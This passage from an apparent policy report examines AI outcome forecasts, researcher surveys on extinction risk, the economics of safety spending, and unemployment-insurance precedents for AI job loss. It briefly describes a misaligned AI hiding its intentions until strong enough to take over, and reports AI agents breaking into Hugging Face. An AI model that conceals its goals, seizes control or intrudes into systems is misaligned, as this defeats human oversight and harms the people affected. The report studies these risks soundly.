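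Another objection is that gradual scenarios combine a slow loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. A political reaction could come early. The first people to lose their jobs in the extreme scenario include managers, lawyers and programmers, who have money and connections, and governments would still depend on human taxpayers and soldiers at that point. Cappelen and colleagues doubted that mass unemployment would lead to a lasting ban on AI, but these workers might demand less than a ban, such as taxes on AI profits, a share of ownership or rules that keep people in charge of the police.

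The best reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable is that an early political response could prevent it. A gradual transition reduces unemployment, but it could also delay that response if displacement falls mainly on young people who never get hired, because no large group would lose its jobs at once.

### Whether a middle outcome would last

Mass unemployment is unlikely to be permanent. If the economy still needs human work, most displaced workers eventually find other jobs, and in Korinek and colleagues' model, long-run wages are typically higher than they would be without AI. If it no longer does, most people live on property or transfers, and the lasting question is whether they can keep these sources of income.

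A small amount of redistribution might be enough to keep workers out of poverty. In the example where labour's share fell to 0.15%, taxing another 0.15% of output and paying it to workers would double every worker's income. Mass poverty is therefore less likely than the fall in labour's share suggests. But the supply of land and energy can't grow as easily as the number of machines, so if AI companies bid up the price of either, the same income would buy less food and housing.

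Over longer periods, the chance of recovering from a mistake matters as much as the chance of making one. People have often recovered from bad governments because those governments needed them. Suppose a society that shares wealth and power widely has a 0.5% chance each year of stopping, and a 5% chance each year of starting again once it has stopped. In the long run, it shares widely 5/(5 + 0.5), or about 91%, of the time. If automated police make the government need people less, and the yearly chance of recovery falls to 0.05%, the society shares widely only about 9% of the time, even though its chance of stopping is unchanged. These rates are invented, but they show how a pleasant middle outcome can become temporary without becoming more likely to end in any given year.

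Middle outcomes look stable as long as people keep some independent power, whether through work that machines can't do, secure ownership, or control of the police and army. If they had none of these, a comfortable society would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever runs the machines. It would probably get worse over time, because a bad ruler could do lasting harm and few people could undo it. The decline could stop well short of extinction, since rulers who aren't hostile to everyone else can support them cheaply.

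People in such a society could be far better off than people today, but Kulveit and colleagues would still count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

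## What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers who have answered surveys on the subject put, on average, about 60% of their probability on moderate outcomes. Most do not expect that AI will almost certainly go either very well or very badly. But they disagree widely, and many think there is a serious chance of extinction.

### Five kinds of outcome

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. In one question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good", such as rapidly growing human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human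 extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. Someone who gave both answers would have put 85% on the three categories in between. The average for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

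About 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, but this isn't evidence of two peaks. A researcher who assigns 10%, 30%, 30%, 25% and 5% to the five categories allows for both extremes, yet the distribution has a single peak in the middle.

Many AI researchers give some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the field isn't divided into confident optimists and confident pessimists. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* reports that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". Among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

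Grace and colleagues chart the 2023 averages for all five categories but don't give the numbers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the 2022 averages as 24% for extremely good, 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14% for extremely bad. These averages have a single peak, at "on balance good". In 2023 they shifted slightly away from the extremes. A different team's 2019 survey found the same pattern, with medians of 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, in the same order.

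### What an average can hide

An average forecast can have one peak even if some of the individual forecasts have two. Suppose 38% of researchers see a 63% chance of an extremely good outcome, a 37% chance of an extremely bad one and no chance of anything in between, while the other 62% rule out both extremes. The average would be almost exactly what AI Impacts found in 2022.

| Outcome | Believers in a fork (38%) | Moderates (62%) | Average of the two | Actual average, 2022 |
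|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 63% | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| On balance good | 0% | 42% | 26% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 0% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 0% | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 37% | 0% | 14% | 14% |

The same average would also appear if every researcher gave the figures in the last column and nobody believed in a fork.

But the average limits how common the two-peaked view can be. Respondents on average put 38% of their probability on the two extremes, so at most about 38% of them can have put all of it there, and at most about 42% can have put 90% or more there. The real shares are probably much smaller, because reaching either limit would require everyone else to rule out both extremes. AI Impacts found that only 9% of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016.

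### A higher estimate of extinction

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, researchers expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

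They also gave a higher chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

A small shift in answers was enough to double the median. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave a chance of at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, just passing half. The new survey also found that 26% of respondents gave a chance of at least 25%.

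This question is less useful for testing bimodality because each person gives only one probability. Someone who puts extinction or disempowerment at 10% might assign the other 90% to something close to utopia or to a world much like today's.

Researchers worried about many outcomes short of extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% said the same of growing inequality and of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. For two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. These answers reflect both likelihood and severity, so a researcher may worry more about disinformation simply because it is almost certain to happen.

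The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Researchers gave them long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and their views may have changed since.

### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

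| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert therefore thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe this century five times as likely. In their written explanations, most forecasters reasoned that governments and society would have less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

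These forecasts aren't directly comparable with the AI Impacts figures. The institute would count an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people as a catastrophe, even if civilisation recovered within decades. Its definition excludes a bloodless takeover that left people permanently powerless, which the AI Impacts question includes.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such events could happen in a middling future or on the way to a very good or very bad one. The risk forecasts leave out the benefits of AI, which the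 institute said its next survey would cover.

The overall chance of catastrophe depends on the figures in the table and on how likely rapid progress is. If rapid and slow progress are equally likely and are the only possibilities, the overall chance by 2100 is 6%. If rapid progress has a 23% chance, the overall chance is about 4%.

The institute at first mistakenly reported that 23% figure as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the report after critics objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the panel.

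The difference matters for bimodality because experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer to the institute's question. One expert may be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another may see a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but only the second expects a bimodal outcome.

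### Disagreement between people

Well-known figures in the field put p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, anywhere from 0 to more than 95%. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) quotes several of these estimates from a list on Wikipedia. LeCun's is 0, and Yudkowsky's is more than 95%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gives 10 to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives 50%. Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a Californian AI safety bill, raised his estimate from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023.

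LeCun and Yudkowsky are too certain about whether AI will cause a catastrophe for either forecast to have substantial peaks at both the good and bad extremes. Hinton gives catastrophe a 50% chance, so his forecast could be bimodal if he expects a very good outcome otherwise.

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, trace much of the disagreement to three views of what AI will do:

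- Under the "dominance doctrine", whoever first builds superintelligence stays in control of it and gains overwhelming military and economic power over everyone else.
- Under the "extinction doctrine", people lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or become permanently powerless.
- Under the "replacement doctrine", machines take over some or most human work, but countries and economies continue in recognisable form.

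Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree about how powerful AI will become, but disagree about whether anyone can control it. Someone who is unsure which group is right has a reason to expect bimodal outcomes. But even the better outcome may not be very good, because whoever wins control of AI could use it to oppress everyone else. Believers in replacement believe AI won't become powerful enough to decide humanity's future. They range from optimists to pessimists but rule out extinction, so their forecasts fall mostly between the extremes.

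Many experts hedge between the views, as Amadori and colleagues point out, and the AI Impacts data suggest that most researchers are uncertain themselves.

Polls that collect one answer per person can't measure how uncertain each person is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on a Romanian technology site, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, 19% somewhat negative and 10% extremely negative. A researcher who chose "somewhat negative" might have been confident in that answer, or might have thought extinction and utopia were both plausible and chosen an answer between them.

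### Who chooses to answer

The groups with the most alarming estimates are usually self-selected. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who attend such events, though the question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later.

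The same caution applies to estimates from people inside the AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. However, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Similarly, the published data from a February 2026 survey of leaders and thinkers in AI safety cover only the 59 participants who agreed to share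 their answers, all from a community that formed around existential risk.

The AI Impacts surveys draw on a much broader group, but only 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't bothered to open the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also warned that the results might be biased towards alarm.

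AI Impacts tried to prevent participation bias in its survey by paying participants and keeping the invitation vague about the subject. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed activists probably didn't dominate the sample. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of an extremely bad outcome. They may have become worried by studying the problem, or studied it because they were already worried.

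Selection can also bias the results in the other direction. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so their researchers are probably under-represented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people might expect AI to become powerful sooner, which could make them more hopeful or more afraid.

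Different kinds of specialists also disagree. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Specialists in existential risk know the arguments best, but they also entered the field because they found those arguments persuasive.

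### How the question changes the answer

Some of the researchers' answers are inconsistent. In 2023, the average probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because extremely bad outcomes include extinction and other disasters. Respondents were also supposed to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist when they estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, which should have raised their answers. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have made them consider the alternatives more carefully, or the word "extinction" in a separate question may have drawn their attention to the worst case.

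AI Impacts gave different respondents another version of the question, which was about the chance that people would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. No individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers can't both be accurate.

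In *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, AI Impacts replies that four differently worded questions all gave medians of 5% or 10%. These medians are good evidence that the typical researcher takes the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that the true chance is close to 5%. They also don't explain why the averages differ so much.

Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Karger and colleagues found that the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they asked the question. People gave much lower figures after seeing examples of the odds of rare events.

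People may also change their answers to suit their audience. One commenter on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years to people who might have found high ones off-putting. In an organisation where most people worry about AI, the same pressure could push answers up.

Researchers would struggle to settle whether outcomes are bimodal with another survey that lets respondents interpret the categories themselves. "On balance good" could describe slightly better medicine or an end to poverty, so the forecast of someone who expected one or the other, with nothing in between, would appear to have a single peak. The categories at the ends are wider still. An "extremely good" future might mean that everyone alive today becomes rich, which Moorhouse and MacAskill could still value at almost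 nothing compared with the best feasible future. The survey therefore can't test Dichotomy, though it is good evidence that most researchers expect something between flourishing and extinction.

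## What counts as a plan and how much preparation is worth

Planners have to decide what to prepare for without waiting for researchers to agree on how AI will turn out. For that decision, how a forecast spreads probability across outcomes matters as much as its average.

Suppose unemployment will be either 4% or 20%, with equal chance. The average is 12%, but a benefits system with room for 12% of the workforce fits neither case. Two thirds of its capacity would go unused at 4%, and it would have no room for two of every five unemployed people at 20%. If the possible rates were instead 10%, 12% and 14%, all equally likely, the average would be the same, but the system would be close to the right size in every case.

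To compare her options, suppose that each percentage point of unused capacity counts as one unit of harm and each point of unmet need counts as three, because going without an income does more harm than paying for idle offices.

| Capacity | Cost if unemployment is 4% | Cost if it is 20% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| 12% | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 20% | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The expected cost of preparing for the average here is always halfway between the costs of preparing for each extreme, so it can't be lower than both. A compromise can do better than both if harm grows faster than the shortfall, but it still fits neither case. A small system that expands when a reliable signal shows unemployment heading for 20% would do better than any fixed size because it would avoid the cost of a mismatch in both cases. The planner should therefore pay up to eight units for the signal and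 the means to expand. Planners call such a signal a trigger, meaning a measurable event, agreed in advance, that starts a particular action.

### When the signal comes too late

Suppose unemployment climbs steadily from 4% to 20% over two years, and the trigger for payments is 8%. Unemployment reaches 8% after six months, and statisticians publish the figure a month later. If the government then needs a year to pass a law and build a payment system, the first payments go out in month 19, when unemployment is almost 17%. If the law and the payment system already exist and payments take a month to start, they go out when unemployment is just over 9%. A trigger of 6% would start payments three months earlier, but ordinary recessions would also set it off.

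Preparing for the worst from the start can be better than waiting for a signal that may come too late. In the example with the table, if the signal comes in time with probability q, waiting for it has an expected cost of 24(1 − q). Preparing for 20% immediately costs 8, so waiting is better only if q is above two thirds.

Signals about AI could easily come late. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for the job market hardly differ before 2027, but diverge within the next three years. A misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, in which case the first clear sign of trouble would be the takeover itself. A trigger for responding to that danger has to come earlier, for example when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, and some safeguards have to be in place without waiting for a trigger.

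### The five questions

An arrangement counts as a plan here if it answers five questions:

1. Who acts?
2. On what trigger?
3. With what authority?
4. With what resources?
5. Has anyone rehearsed it?

These questions follow ordinary practice in emergency planning. *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's manual for state and local planners, calls for plans that assign responsibilities, set out lines of authority, and list the staff, equipment and other resources available. It also calls for testing those plans in exercises. British regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 require emergency plans to include a procedure for deciding whether an emergency has occurred, including what the trigger is and who judges whether it has been met. Plans must also provide for exercises and staff training.

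Many documents that people call plans answer only one or two of the questions.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Unemployment may reach 20% by 2030 | Any action |
| Principle | Workers should share in the gains from AI | A person who must do something |
| Proposal | Congress should extend benefits when unemployment passes 8% | Authority and money, until Congress agrees |
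| Voluntary pledge | An AI company promises to retrain the people its products displace | Anyone who can hold the company to it |
| Plan | By law, the labour department extends benefits at 8%, from a reserve fund, through a system it tests every year | Nothing on the list |

A voluntary pledge can come close to being a plan if the company names the person in charge, sets a trigger for action and provides a budget. But the pledge matters most when keeping it becomes expensive, and the company can rewrite it at that point.

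Even a long, detailed plan can be unworkable. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". Organisations write them to persuade regulators and the public that a danger is under control when nobody knows how to control it. His cases include civil-defence plans for nuclear war, which drew on experience with natural disasters that only superficially resembled nuclear war.

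Another of his cases is the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The county concluded that no evacuation could work and refused to take part in one, so the power company wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic. The plan named who would act and provided the staff, but a New York court ruled in 1985 that a private company had no legal power to carry it out.

The plan for oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound failed because the resources it relied on weren't ready. Under the plan, a barge with clean-up equipment was supposed to reach a spill within about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the barge was out of service and its equipment was ashore, so it took more than twelve hours to arrive. A surprise drill that week would have exposed the problem. Fantasy documents can be worse than having no plan, because they help an organisation get permission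 to continue the dangerous activity.

### What a 1% risk of death is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what preparation is worth using the value of a statistical life, which governments already use for road safety and pollution. It measures how people trade money against small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a figure of roughly that size.

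At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

American GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's income. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP, though Jones gives 5%. The estimate counts only people alive now. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He admits that the comparison has many limits and that few people think 4% was ideal.

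The 5% is an upper limit because it is what people should pay to remove the whole risk. In the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the estimate incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending would be.

His 2025 paper adds effectiveness with a simple formula. If people spend a share x of GDP each year for T years, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Tx).

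Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. In ten million simulations with varied assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of them.

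These recommendations look too high for the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch appears to arise because the model includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost would lower every positive recommendation in the simulations. In the main case the recommendation would fall to zero, because the first 1% of GDP costs $850 a person and reduces risk by an amount worth about $350. That spending would break even at a risk of roughly 2.5%.

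But the case for substantial spending doesn't depend on this model. Spending 1% of GDP for a year pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 12,000. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% needs to believe that the money would remove slightly less than a hundredth of it. For someone who accepts the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gives in surveys, the required share is much smaller, if the danger falls within their lifetime. The first billions might also reduce the risk by much more than the formula assumes, if they paid for cheap and neglected research.

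In the 2026 slides, Jones says a smaller sum of $100 billion, or a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify. That is about $280 a person, which is worth paying if the spending lowers each person's risk of dying by 1 in 35,000. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety work, because AI companies don't bear most of the risk they create.

### When the risk outweighs the growth

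Jones assumes that companies will build powerful AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether anyone should build it. They imagine a planner who cares about human welfare and can choose whether to build it.

Four probabilities determine the danger in their model: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which begin well can't adapt to new information (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is

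p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%.

The planner then compares two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With one, it grows by perhaps 30% a year if the AI has the right goals, and everyone dies if it doesn't. Growiec and Prettner measure the welfare from consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where θ is the degree of risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). Future welfare counts for 3% less with each year of delay.

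| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, their planner would build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%. If extinction was certain to follow eventually, she would build it only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising as people grew richer, she would never build it.

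The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on how well off people already are. The results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times what a person needs to survive, which would mean someone could live on about a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have more than 99% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth could add almost nothing. If survival instead costs $1,000 a year, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%. Both figures are below many published estimates of p(doom), but someone who puts the risk at 3% would reject it under the first and accept it under the second.

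The comparison also leaves out a middle option. Growiec and Prettner assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because human decisions would slow everything down. But at a risk aversion of 1.5, 10% annual growth under human control would provide about two thirds of the welfare gain from 30% growth, without the risk of a takeover. If such growth is possible, the planner has a strong reason to prefer it to either extreme.

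Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI. Even with θ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, this would delay reaching any given standard of living by only about seven years. This result doesn't mean that a government should spend 87.5% of today's income.

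### Returns on spending and the cost of delay

Money improves safety only if someone knows how to spend it effectively. In a forum discussion of Jones's paper, *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, one commenter asks how much risk reduction each dollar buys. As evidence that the work is hard, the commenter points out that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of making it worse. A sudden $100 billion a year might therefore do more harm than good. This is a good reason to increase spending gradually and check results along the way, but it applies less to drills, monitoring and payment systems, which planners already know how to set up.

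Governments may also underspend because they think a disaster is likely. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it. One possible reason is Thorstad's point that people who survive one danger may die from the next. In Jones's model, spending instead rises with the risk, because there is a single danger that money can reduce.

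Preparation that slows AI down may also let people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly eight billion. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive. If one counts only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The threshold is lower if one also counts future generations, or if most of the people saved would live only a few more years. Jones reports from earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might shorten the period in which a society can build deadly technology but isn't yet rich enough to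 spend much on safety.

Delay is easiest to justify when a planner can say what the extra time is for. A six-month pause to finish a particular test has a known downside and could change a decision, whereas the benefit of an open-ended pause depends on what people do with the time.

### Planning without a probability

All these calculations need a probability, and nobody has a reliable one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single number mixes up randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the three sides you haven't seen. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, leaves out that range.

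In Lohn's terms, the 1/6 is Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 is Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. An expert can describe a risk with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Without the ignorance term, the ordinary probability is C/(C + N).

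Two experts who both put p(doom) at 25% may therefore mean very different things. One might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. The other might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, and finds a catastrophe 99.7% plausible (C plus ignorance).

The distinction also matters when a government combines advice. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, they have separate evidence for the danger and none against it, so their combined Belief rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, a standard method called Dempster's rule lowers the combined figure to about 4%. Another method, Yager's rule, treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

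Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give conflicting and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. He doesn't offer a rule for spending, and one would be hard to derive from his numbers. If a life is valued at $10 million, the estimates of the expert with almost complete ignorance would justify spending $10,000 a person based on Belief and nearly $10 million based on Plausibility. Plausibility alone can't be used to rank dangers either, because it is high for almost anything that people know little about, including utopia.

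He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a disaster will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A planner can use the answers to decide what kind of preparation to fund. If experts know a danger well and put it at 25%, she should pay for protection now. If they say 25% because they know almost nothing, it is worth more to fund research, monitoring, and cheap measures that she can expand when a trigger is met.

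## Plans for large-scale job loss

Unemployment insurance is the only arrangement in most rich countries for which all five questions have an answer, at least for an ordinary recession. In the United States, state agencies pay benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. State and federal laws authorize the agencies to do this, and taxes on employers fund the system. The Covid-19 pandemic tested it more severely than any exercise would have.

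### Unemployment insurance and the pandemic

American unemployment benefits replace part of a worker's former wage, usually for up to 26 weeks. A federal programme from 1970, Extended Benefits, adds 13 or 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Under one optional trigger, a state qualifies when its unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 1.1 times the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. The comparison with earlier years works for recessions because they end. If AI raised a state's unemployment from 4% to 10% and kept it there, the extra weeks would stop after about two years, even though jobs were no easier to find.

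*AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026) describes how a sudden shock hit the unemployment insurance system in spring 2020. The brief was written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. New claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The previous record, from 1982, was 695,000. Nearly every state's computer system crashed.

Congress improvised three programmes. One covered people whom ordinary unemployment insurance excluded, another provided extra weeks of benefits, and a third added $600 a week. Together they paid $850 billion to 53 million people, an average of about $16,000 each. Evermore credits this aid with keeping the economic shock short.

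But paying the right people on time was very hard. Criminals filed so many false claims that some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud. The $600 supplement expired in July 2020, and a smaller replacement ran out of money in September, before half the states had started paying it. In the autumn, states asked people they had already paid to explain why they had been unemployed in each week. States counted anyone who didn't answer as overpaid, including people who had never received the question.

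Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to fight fraud and speed up payments. It halved the funding for these improvements in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received. Many states would therefore still have weaknesses they have known about since 2020 if a shock from AI came.

The pandemic is also a poor guide to a lasting shock. Many of the people who lost work in spring 2020 went back to the same employer within months, so the emergency programmes mostly had to support them until it reopened, rather than help millions of people whose occupations had permanently shrunk.

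### Help for one cause of job loss

Trade adjustment assistance, which Congress created in 1962, is the closest American precedent for helping people who lose their jobs to one particular cause. According to OnLabor, a blog on labour law, workers had to show that a cause such as foreign competition or offshoring had contributed to their job loss. They could then get longer unemployment benefits, help with job searches and moving, and tax credits for health insurance. Older workers could also get income support.

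Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, served five million people over 60 years, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was designed for. Congress let it lapse in 2022. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI would add about 14 million people to the unemployed in less than four years.

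A similar programme for AI would have even more trouble deciding who qualifies. The cause of layoffs is fairly clear when a factory moves abroad, but if a law firm buys AI software, loses a client and dismisses ten people in the same year, nobody can easily say which of them AI displaced. The economist Raghuram Rajan raises this problem in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, and expects it to create pressure for generous benefits regardless of why people lost their jobs.

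Trade assistance and unemployment insurance also require people to have lost a job, but the best American evidence of harm from AI so far concerns people aged 22 to 25 whom firms never hired. Someone who leaves university and finds no work has usually paid too little into the system to receive benefits.

### Bills, state laws and a city's reserves

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) described the American response in June as "a soup, not a plan". Its complaint is that popular proposals address different problems on very different timescales, and that nobody has fitted them together. It sorts them into four kinds:

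- Brakes slow down automation without discouraging firms from using AI in other ways.
- Steers influence the choices of employers and workers, for instance by rewarding firms that use AI to assist staff.
- Buffers reduce the harm from losing a job, as unemployment insurance does.
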